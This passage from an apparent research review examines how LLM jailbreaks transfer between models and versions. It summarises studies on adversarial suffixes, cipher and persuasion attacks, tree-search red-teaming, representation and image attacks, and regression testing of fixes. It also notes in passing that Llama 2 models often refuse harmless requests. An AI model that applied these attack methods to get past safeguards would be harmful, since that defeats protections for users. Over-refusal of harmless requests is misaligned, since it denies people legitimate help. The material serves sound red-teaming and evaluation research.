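On average, 252 attacks succeed on the vulnerable model and 54 on the robust one. Replaying the successful attacks gives this matrix:

| Attacks found on | Replayed on the vulnerable model | Replayed on the robust model |
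|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable model | 54% | 17% |
| Robust model | 81% | 44% |

The toy model reproduces the main features of the competition's matrix. About half of the attacks succeed again when repeated on the model they came from. Attacks from the robust model transfer well, while those from the vulnerable model transfer badly, because the robust model filters out weak attacks. The strongest attacks make up more than half of the successes on the robust model, but only 16 percent of those on the vulnerable model.

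The gap in the competition was even wider, since the rate from Qwen to Opus was 0 percent rather than 17. This could be because someone attacking a vulnerable model can stop as soon as a simple attack succeeds, and may never try a strong one. If people had used only the weakest attacks on the vulnerable model in this example, the transfer rate to the robust model would have been 0.7 percent. We would expect the lopsided matrix with or without deeper weaknesses, so it is not evidence for them.

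TRAP provides some evidence against the idea. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22 percent of its ordinary tasks, and attacks on it may have succeeded only 17 percent of the time partly because it couldn't use the websites. The attacks that did succeed still transferred slightly better on average than those that succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 83 percent of its ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate was enough to produce a high transfer rate, whether or not good defences caused the low success rate.

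Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a more flexible version of the strength-and-threshold model to six safety benchmarks, each covering between 29 and 82 models. The probability that a model responds safely to a test item is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's safety score, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which describes how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The fitted scores put the models in almost the same order as their ordinary success rates, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Discrimination varied a lot between items, so strength alone is too simple a description of an attack. The high correlations are weak evidence that one score per model is enough, however. The scores came from the same responses as the rates, and would probably have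 matched them closely even if the models had several different kinds of weakness.

To test the deeper-weakness account, researchers would need to compare attacks of equal strength from different sources. They could run attacks found on Opus and attacks found on Qwen many times on several other models, pair those with matching success rates, and then try each pair on a further set of models. If only strength matters, both attacks in a pair should do equally well. If the Opus attacks consistently do better, they have some other advantage. Each attack needs many runs because an attack found on Opus is likely to be stronger than a few unlucky runs suggest, so it could beat its Qwen match even if only strength mattered. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model, so their data can't support this comparison.

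Researchers can also look for reversals, in which an attack works better on a model that is otherwise more robust. If robustness were a single scale, the more robust model would be harder to break with every attack, apart from chance. Xu and colleagues ran each attack method separately on each model and found clear exceptions. Averaged over 13 methods, the success rate was 59.2 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 23.2 percent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a method that puts the request into cipher succeeded 9.5 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.5 percent on Claude. A single scale can't explain this reversal, but the result doesn't show that Claude's weakness is more fundamental, because GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been worse at reading the cipher.

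## Why some findings transfer and others do not

Differences in attack strength can explain much of a transfer matrix, but not why some attacks work better on the model that is otherwise harder to break. Researchers have proposed several reasons why one prompt might break several models:

- The models learned from similar text, so they respond similarly to unusual prompts.
- They represent text internally in similar ways, so a prompt that misleads one also misleads the others.
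- Their safety training left the same gaps.
- The attack is strong enough to work on most models, even if they have little in common.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate, since similar training data could produce similar representations. The most useful experiments change one factor and keep the rest fixed.

### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of mostly meaningless text that a computer search finds and adds to the end of a harmful request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for suffixes on small open-weight models called Vicuna and Guanaco. They then replayed the suffixes on commercial models, using 388 requests that had played no part in the search:

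| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the bottom row, each request had up to four attempts. On PaLM 2 it had up to 32, because the researchers sampled eight responses per suffix and counted a request as successful if any response was.

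Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses and was therefore partly a copy of it. They suggested testing this by making similar copies of other commercial models and searching for suffixes on those copies.

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), ran the same kind of search on the same source models and tested the results on 13 open-weight models. The suffixes sometimes worked on MPT, Guanaco and Koala, but they barely raised the success rate on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

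The suffixes found on the 13B model failed to transfer to the 7B model, but this is weak evidence about transfer because they barely worked on the 13B model itself. They raised the attack success rate there by an average of only 4 percentage points.

The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 388 new ones | The 25 used in the search |
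| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Trained classifier |
| Result reported | Best suffix, or any of several | Average of three suffixes, minus the baseline |
| Length of search | 500 steps | About 1,730 steps on average |

The longer search could have reduced transfer. In one of the 2023 searches, success on other models rose during the first half and fell during the second, which suggests that the suffix had become too specialised to its source models.

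To find out which differences mattered, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with its original settings. They got similar results on four of the models from the 2023 study, but the suffixes still failed on Llama 2 7B. They conclude that the results differ mainly because the studies tested different models. The failure on Llama 2 supports this, but the successes are limited evidence of transfer because the suffix search had also used three of the four models as source models, so only MPT was a new target.

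The search method can also limit transfer. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed two unnecessary constraints from the suffix optimisation. With Llama 3 8B as the source model, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4 to 50.3 percent, and success on the source rose from 31.5 to 85.2 percent. The average rate on the other models was about 0.6 times the source rate both before and after the change, as we would expect if the suffixes had simply become stronger. With Llama 2 7B as the source, this ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64, so greater strength on the source doesn't account for the whole gain there.

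### Attack strength and similar representations

A language model converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers, which researchers call its internal representations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether attacks transfer better between models with similar representations.

Twenty open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each answered 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and an AI judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

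To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it, and compared these lists of neighbours between models:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one

If two models shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for each prompt, the combined list would have 140 neighbours and the similarity would be 60/140, or 0.43. The prompts were harmless, so the measure didn't depend on what the models refuse.

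AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC over the two directions of transfer tended to be higher for models with more similar representations. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one.

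The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The AUROC also measures only whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, not how many work.

This correlation can't establish that similar representations cause transfer. Models with similar representations often share a developer, training data, and safety training, any of which could explain why the same prompts break them.

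Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity between models directly. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained each source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They also included the source's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source succeeded more often on the target after this training than before. Attacks developed on the retrained source also transferred better than those developed on the original.

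The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares the same pair of models before and after one change. The target stayed the same, so its training data, safety training and general vulnerability can't explain the increase. The source was also never given the target's responses to harmful requests, so it couldn't directly copy the gaps in the target's refusals.

Another possible explanation is that the training made the source harder to jailbreak, so fewer weak prompts counted as strong on it. The remaining prompts would then transfer better because they were stronger on average, as in the strength-and-threshold model. Training the source on harmless answers from an unrelated third model would help test this. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, the source's resemblance to that target could not explain the increase.

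Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. The three interventions are good evidence that similarity matters, but they don't show how much of the transfer it explains. Both models in each pair had already received safety training, so they could still have shared gaps in that training.

### What a suffix changes inside a model

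Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for changes in a model's representations that predict whether a suffix will work. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

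Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful prompts minus the average representation of harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's representations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. For each combination of request and suffix, the researchers measured three things:

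- how strongly the request alone points in the refusal direction
- how far the suffix pushes the representation away from that direction
- how far the suffix moves the representation in other directions

The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. With the other measures held at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and 37 on Llama 2 7B. On the fourth model, Vicuna, the request itself mattered more. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, helping the attack on two models and hurting it on the other two.

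When a suffix found for one request was tried on others, similarity of meaning between the requests explained at most 4.8 percent of the variation in success. A statistical model based on the three refusal measures and their interactions explained between 19 and 69 percent.

Most of these results concern transfer between requests on the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. When they replayed suffixes from Llama on Qwen, the push away from refusal again predicted success. In the other direction, none of the measures had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few attacks succeeded. The study therefore gives more evidence about how a suffix defeats a refusal than about why the same suffix would do so on two different models.

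Ball and colleagues also tried to change success rates by changing these measures. They reworded requests to point more or less in the refusal direction. As predicted, requests that pointed more in that direction tended to succeed less often, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1 percent and about 3 percent of the variation in success.

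In another experiment, researchers altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push away from refusal. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.38 to 2.14 percent, but the two most extreme settings lowered it below its original level. Favouring movement in other directions raised the rate from 1.45 to 2.65 percent at best. These gains are probably somewhat overstated because they come from the best-performing settings, an effect known as the winner's curse. The interventions support the idea that the measures affect success, but the effects are much smaller than the statistical analysis might suggest.

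### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Models can behave similarly without having identical representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to explain why some kinds of attack transfer and others don't.

Two tiny networks might each represent an input as two numbers. The first network stores a particular input as (3, 7) and outputs the first number. The second stores it as (7, 3) and outputs the second number. If the order is reversed like this for every input, the two outputs always match, so changing the input affects both equally. But adding 5 to the first stored number in each network changes the first network's output from 3 to 8 and leaves the second network's output at 3.

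The general proof replaces the swap with any reversible linear transformation, Q. If w describes how the first network turns its representation into an output, adding δ to the representation has these effects:

change in the first network = w · δ

change in the second network = w · (Qδ)

The best attack on the first network has the same effect on the second only if their representations line up in a particular way. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the effect on the second network is equally likely to go in either direction. With 3,000 numbers in each representation, the average size of that effect, regardless of direction, is about 1.5 percent of the effect on the first network.

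The proof shows that attacks on representations can fail to transfer even between models that behave exactly alike. It doesn't explain why text jailbreaks transfer between real models, because it assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input. Real models don't, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such models differ by more than a rotation.

The researchers tested the distinction on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks that changed the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, or slightly less well. Attacks that changed the representations inside the network transferred much less, although changes to the first layer sometimes transferred.

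In the language model experiment, the attacks inserted numbers directly into the representation of the prompt instead of adding words. They broke some source models but almost never worked on independently developed ones. Results on the source models varied a lot between runs, so this experiment is less conclusive than the one with image classifiers.

Representation attacks did transfer among 13 closely related models: a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 12 models made by training it further on three datasets. Many attacks worked as well on the other models as on the model they were developed on. The average cosine similarity between representations, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones.

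This is consistent with the result from Angell and colleagues, because the two papers measure different kinds of similarity. Rotating a model's representations leaves every prompt with the same neighbours, so two models can score perfectly on the neighbour measure and have a cosine similarity near zero. A text jailbreak could transfer between them while an attack on their representations does not.

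### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Two studies in 2024, one led by Rylan Schaeffer and the other by Javier Rando, found that images optimised to jailbreak one of these models did not work on others. Even optimising an image on eight models at once did not help.

Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the way many of these models process images. A vision component converts the image into numbers, and an adapter converts those into representations the language model can use. Because the adapters differ, the same image can reach two language models in very different forms. In this respect, an image attack resembles an attack on representations, although the attacker changes only the pixels.

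The researchers tested this account on vision-language models with adapters. They searched for text suffixes on two models at a time and replayed them, without images, on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed every time on some targets and never on others, and it tended to work best on targets built on the same language model as the source. Sharing a vision component made little or no difference.

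The researchers compared how the models represented ordinary images after the adapter and found no similar pairs. They then bypassed the adapter and optimised the representations that the language model receives. These attacks transferred, which is good evidence that the adapter was the main obstacle.

The explanation has been tested only on models with adapters. Rando's team also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models represent images differently too, but did not test them.

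### Shared data and shared safety training

The 150 small models built by Chang and colleagues allow a more direct test of whether training data explains transfer. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The researchers then calculated how closely the success rates of individual prompts matched between models, correcting for random variation in the responses:

| What the two models share | Correlation | Chance that a prompt with a success rate of at least 90% on one also has one on the other |
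|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data mixture nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a data mixture raised the correlation by only 0.03, while sharing a pretrained model raised it by another 0.17. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same data and random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844. The data had a larger effect on models' average attack success rates, accounting for about half of the variation, although this estimate is very uncertain.

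The correlation between models with different data was still 0.779. This may be partly because all of these models had the same basic design and safety training, and their data mixtures came from only five groups of sources. Some prompts may also have been strong enough to work on nearly all of the models. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model were 92 percent as successful on models with different data as on that model.

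The judge counted many refusals as successes, so the success rates are too high. But when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, results still matched more closely between models that shared a pretrained base than between models that shared only their data.

Experiments by Meade and colleagues provide some evidence that the method of safety training may affect whether an attack transfers. The six models that resisted suffixes had gone through preference training, which uses judgments about which of several responses is better. Models trained only on example answers were much easier to break.

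In one test, a model learned another model's refusals but not its resistance to attack. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on responses from the safety-trained version, and the new model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the safety-trained one. But after 100 steps of searching for adversarial suffixes, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on the new model and not at all on the safety-trained one.

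It is less clear that preference training was responsible. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method, both versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference training to help. The resistant models also came from different developers, and several had been tested extensively by people trying to break them.

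### Does capability explain resistance?

A more capable model might resist attacks better because it understands what the user is trying to do. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were language models without their usual safeguards. They wrote new prompts for each target, so the study measures resistance to adapted attacks rather than to reused prompts.

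The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They defined the gap between an attacker and a target as

gap = ln[ a / (1 − a) ] − ln[ t / (1 − t) ]

where a and t are the attacker's and the target's exam scores. Their median trend predicts a success rate of

1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

If the attacker and target models have the same score, the predicted success rate is 31 percent. If the attacker scores 50 percent and the target 73 percent, it falls to about 7 percent. Both rates are for the most successful of the attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

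The highest success rate on each target followed a similar curve, which explained 83 percent of the variation when the researchers left out four of the 29 targets. Those four, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. The researchers attribute this to safety training. Llama 2 models often refuse even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

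Capability therefore helps predict resistance, but a model can be robust without being especially capable. Llama 2 7B and 13B, two of the exceptions, also resisted the suffixes that Meade and colleagues replayed. Safety training may partly explain the general trend, since developers may put more work into protecting their most capable models. The study could not separate the effects of capability and safety training because developers rarely publish how much safety training they do.

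Greater capability can also be a weakness when an attack uses a cipher that less capable models can't read.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a tester finds a text jailbreak on Model A and wants to know where else it will work. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the jailbreak should work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training data | Models that learned from much the same text | It works no better on these models than on others |
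| Similar representations | Models built from A or trained on its answers | It works no better on these models than on equally vulnerable models that represent text differently |
| Shared gaps in safety training | Models with the same safety training as A, even if their base models differ | Changing the safety training makes no difference |
| A strong attack | Most models that other attacks can break | It often fails on a vulnerable model but works on a robust one |
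| Limited capability | Models less capable than the attacker, if they can understand the prompt | Success is unrelated to capability among models with similar safety training |

The best-supported prediction is that a jailbreak that works on model A will also work on models built from the same pretrained model, provided that their later safety training is similar. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that this prediction is much less reliable for a model that shares only A's training data. A jailbreak that succeeds on nearly every attempt against A is also more likely to transfer than one that succeeds occasionally, but this means little unless A is reasonably robust.

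A tester can separate some of the explanations by choosing the panel carefully. Comparing two models with the same base but different safety training would show how much the safety training matters. A second pair, with the same safety training on different bases, would show the effect of the base. The tester should also run several other jailbreaks on all four models, because if a model fails against every jailbreak, its failure against this one does little to explain why this one worked.

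For an image jailbreak, the prediction depends on how the target processes images. If the target's adapter differs from A's, the jailbreak will probably fail, even if both models are built on the same language model and the same text jailbreaks work on both.

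## The same finding on successive versions of a model

In January, a tester reports a jailbreak that works on 60 percent of requests, but in June it works on only 5 percent. The developer may have fixed the weakness, or the tester may have reached a different system under the same name. Even if the model itself has improved, the lower rate doesn't show how many other attacks the model now resists.

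### What can change behind one name

A developer can retrain a model, add a filter, rewrite the system prompt, or change a default such as the reasoning level. The company hosting the model can change the hardware or the precision of the stored parameters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that some providers might switch to smaller models when traffic is heavy. Providers often offer a fixed version name to signal that a model will stay the same, but users have no practical way to check.

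Some changes are unintended by the developer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt three times, which its developer blamed on rogue employees and a bad update. A tester who replayed a jailbreak on one of those days could have mistaken the effects of an unintended change for a new version of the model.

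To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a model hosted by a particular company, every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens). These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from two periods, then shuffled the measurements between the periods many times to see how often chance produced as large a difference.

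They found 37 likely changes. The yearly rate per endpoint was 2.2 at one company, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. A tester who waited six months between two runs on the same endpoint could expect about one change at Fireworks and 0.4 at Chutes.

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so the method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses only the response text. It searches for short prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely at temperature zero, so repeated requests sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and repeated requests then return the same token every time.

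A tester could run one of these checks before each replay. Neither shows what has changed, and both could miss a new filter that acts only on harmful requests. The most reliable control is to run the finding on the old and new versions on the same day, but providers retire models quickly. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues studied in 2023 were due to be retired the following year. If the old version is gone, the tester can at least score its saved responses again with the current judge.

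### Choosing an alarm threshold

Since a language model can fail a regression test by chance, the tester has to choose how many successful attacks should raise an alarm.

Suppose a fix has reduced a jailbreak's success rate to 5 percent, and extensive testing has established that figure. After each update, the tester sends the same 100 requests inside the jailbreak template, once each, and raises an alarm if at least c succeed. If every request has the same probability of success, p, the probability of an alarm is

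P(alarm) = Σ from x = c to 100 of [ 100! / (x! (100 − x)!) ] × p^x × (1 − p)^(100 − x)

The false alarm rate is this probability when p is still 5 percent. The power is the same probability when p has risen, and it depends on the size of the rise.

| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate | Power if the rate rises to 10% | Power if the rate rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 12.8% | 79% | 99% |
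| 10 successes | 2.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 12 successes | 0.4% | 30% | 84% |

With a threshold of ten, the tester would miss a doubling of the success rate almost half the time. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. Sending more requests can reduce both missed changes and false alarms. With 400 requests and a threshold of 30, the tester would detect a doubling about 96 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent.

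Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A tester who ran the 100 requests every week, with a threshold of ten, would have a 77 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The tester could run a second batch after each alarm and act only if it also reaches ten, which cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 4 percent. The chance of detecting a doubling in any one week falls to 30 percent, but if the higher rate persists, the tester has a 76 percent chance of detecting it within four weeks.

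This assumes that the old rate is well known. If the 5 percent came from one test with 5 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. In that case, the tester should compare the old and new results directly, request by request if possible.

A single threshold for the whole test can also hide a change in part of it, so Ma and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each group of similar cases. In their study of toxic comments, one model update raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points on general web comments and lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions between programmers.

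The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Between two versions that OpenAI offered under the name gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the web comments fell from 76.7 to 67.1 percent with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3 to 77.4 percent when the prompt included examples. A regression test for a jailbreak therefore needs several wordings and several kinds of request, with stricter thresholds to allow for the extra comparisons.

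### Four reasons why a finding stops working

A lower success rate, like Grok 4's in Barton-Cooper's later test, doesn't show why a finding has stopped working. To help find out, a tester might write 20 versions of the jailbreak before disclosing the finding, measure them all on the current model, and choose ten at random to hold back. They also need a few unrelated, undisclosed attacks.

If the developer blocked only the exact text of the disclosed versions, those versions will fail on the new model, but the held-back ones will work about as well as before.

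Training against the technique should also protect the model from the held-back versions of the attack, but unrelated attacks will still work. This test is useful only if the versions of the attack differ by more than a few synonyms. Otherwise, a narrow fix could block all of them and look like resistance to the whole technique.

A general defence, such as a filter that checks every answer for dangerous content, should also stop attacks that the developer has never seen. The tester should also send harmless requests on similar topics, because a model that had simply become more reluctant to answer anything would resist every attack too.

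An attack may also fail because the model can't follow it. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones because they couldn't carry out complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant responses. To check for this, the tester can put a harmless request inside the same template. If the attack uses a cipher, for example, the tester could ask for a soup recipe in that cipher. A garbled reply suggests that the model couldn't read the request, while a refusal suggests that it recognised the template.

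| Reason | Held-back versions | Unrelated attacks | Harmless request in a held-back version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer blocked the exact text | Still work | Still work | Answered |
| The developer trained against the technique | Fail | Still work | Answered or refused |
| A general defence improved | Fail | Fail | Answered |
| The model can't follow the attack | Fail | Simple ones still work | Garbled or irrelevant answer |

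Real results may be mixed. For example, both halves of the set might succeed 60 percent of the time on the old model, while on the new one the disclosed half succeeds 2 percent of the time and the held-back half 45 percent. The fix would then mostly cover the disclosed texts but also block some similar ones. The random split matters because a tester who disclosed the ten best versions would be comparing strong attacks with weak ones.

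Holding back attacks that work keeps the developer from fixing the problems they reveal, so the tester should hand over the remaining versions after the retest and write new ones for the next release. Once the tester has run a held-back version on a hosted model, it is no longer completely secret, because the provider may keep a record of the requests.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study with a panel of five judges, compared three Claude models. It ran two kinds of attack on all three. In tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts and develops the most promising ones using the target's responses. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, without feedback. Both attacks used the same 7,826 harmful requests on every model.

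| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, among attempts with a response | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, among attempts with a response | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell in the point release, Fable 5.1. The combined rate for Fable 5.1 is higher than the rate for Opus 4.8, so the whole gain disappeared, although the paper's conclusion says that only most of it did.

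The requests, attack settings and judges were the same for all three models, but Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacking model from the same Qwen family. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco acknowledges this, but argues that a better attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas the increase was much larger for persuasion. This argument is weak because the quality of the attacker's writing may matter more for persuasion, which is a one-shot attack, than for a search, which can recover from a badly written prompt.

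Franco also points out that tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 percent on Fable 5 to 5.5 percent on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker would not explain this drop. But the second round of tree search also used a different model to score responses during the attack, and the judges received only the responses that this model had flagged. If it missed more successful attacks than the earlier scoring model, that would also lower the measured rate.

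An 18-fold rise in persuasion is large for a switch between two attackers of similar size, so Fable 5.1 probably lost some robustness. Running Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much, but Franco has not done this.

Fable 5 gave an empty response to nearly half of all attempts. When Franco left those out, as in the lower half of the table, tree search was almost as successful on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came mainly from answering less often. The overall rates are still the right measure of the whole product. The rates among answered attempts come from a different set of prompts for each model.

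The ranking of the models depends partly on the scoring rule. Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate whether success required a harmful verdict from one of the five judges or from all five. Opus 4.8 looked slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two harmful verdicts were enough, and better when success required three or more.

How the versions compare also depends on the type of request. In cybersecurity, the combined rate was 9.2 percent on Opus 4.8, 0.3 percent on Fable 5 and 1.2 percent on Fable 5.1. A tester who replayed only cybersecurity requests would have concluded that the Fable models were far safer than Opus 4.8 and that little had changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On requests about crime and economic harm, Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three, with a rate of 13.5 percent.

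### Old and new attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol

In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) introduced a new jailbreak and tested it in May 2026, alongside four older attacks. After disclosing it to model providers, they ran all five on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 50 requests from AdvBench, none of the older attacks succeeded according to either of two judges. One variant of the new attack succeeded on 38 percent of the requests according to one judge and 36 percent according to the other.

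A tester who used only the older attacks would have reported that the model resisted all 50 requests, although another attack succeeded on more than a third of them. Those older attacks could still have a true success rate of almost 6 percent, which is compatible with 0 successes out of 50. On 80 requests from HarmBench, one of them succeeded three times and another succeeded twice.

The other two older attacks also scored zero on HarmBench, but OpenAI's filters rejected their prompts before they reached the model and returned labels for cybersecurity or biology policy. These zeros are therefore evidence only about the filters.

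The new attack was much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the frontier models in the original test. Any of the first three reasons could explain this, since the provider knew about the attack and the model had changed. He and Li reran the same two variants, so they can't tell a narrow fix from a broader improvement. The two judges also disagreed about the second variant. One judged it successful on 8 percent of the AdvBench requests, and the other on 50 percent. A tester who changed judges between versions could have mistaken that difference for a major fix or a serious regression.

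### Longer runs of versions

Huang and colleagues looked for a longer trend by running 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. They used 60 harmful questions and counted a success only when the response answered the original question completely. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a family.

This is good evidence that newer models resist these 11 methods better, but weaker evidence that they resist jailbreaks in general, because their developers could have trained against methods that were already public. Some methods did worse than their original papers reported because they changed the question so much that the model answered something else, which the stricter definition of success doesn't count.

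Even when a security problem generally declines across successive versions of a model, a version in the middle can be worse. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) studied the security of code written by 32 models from seven families, including three successive versions of each family's main model. The researchers gave the models 119 ordinary programming tasks, rather than attacking them, and tested whether each program worked and whether it was secure. One measure was the share of tasks for which at least one of 50 programs worked but none of the working programs was secure.

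In the Z.ai family, this share rose by 4.2 percentage points from the first version to the second, then fell to 7.7 points below its starting level. Someone who tested only the first and newest versions would have seen an improvement and missed the worse version in between. Qwen's share rose by 7.4 points at the second version, a model specialised for code, and Moonshot's rose by 3.6 points. None of these three increases appeared when the researchers considered only one program per task.

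Individual weaknesses could also return in a family that was improving overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code with one type of arithmetic error, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of that error among the newest models. Insecure code and jailbreaks are different problems, so these rates don't apply to jailbreaks, but both are reasons to test every release, because comparing two versions shows only the net change between them. In Franco's study, comparing only Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 would have suggested steady progress.

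### Replaying an attack and searching for a new one

A replay doesn't show how hard it would be to find another attack that works. A tester who wants to know this has to search again on each new version.

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques in three stages to save money. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran only the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted those with a success rate above 75 percent as universal.

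The tests included two successive versions of Grok, 4.3 and 4.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had any universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had a similar or larger number than Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. A replay limited to biology would have made the problem look fixed.

Of the 500 combinations that an experienced tester chose, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, far more than among the 1,000 random ones. The number of successful attacks therefore depends heavily on who selects them, so a fair comparison with a later version requires the same selection.

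The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how long its experts need to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team took about 10 minutes to break the older one and more than seven hours to break the newer one. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

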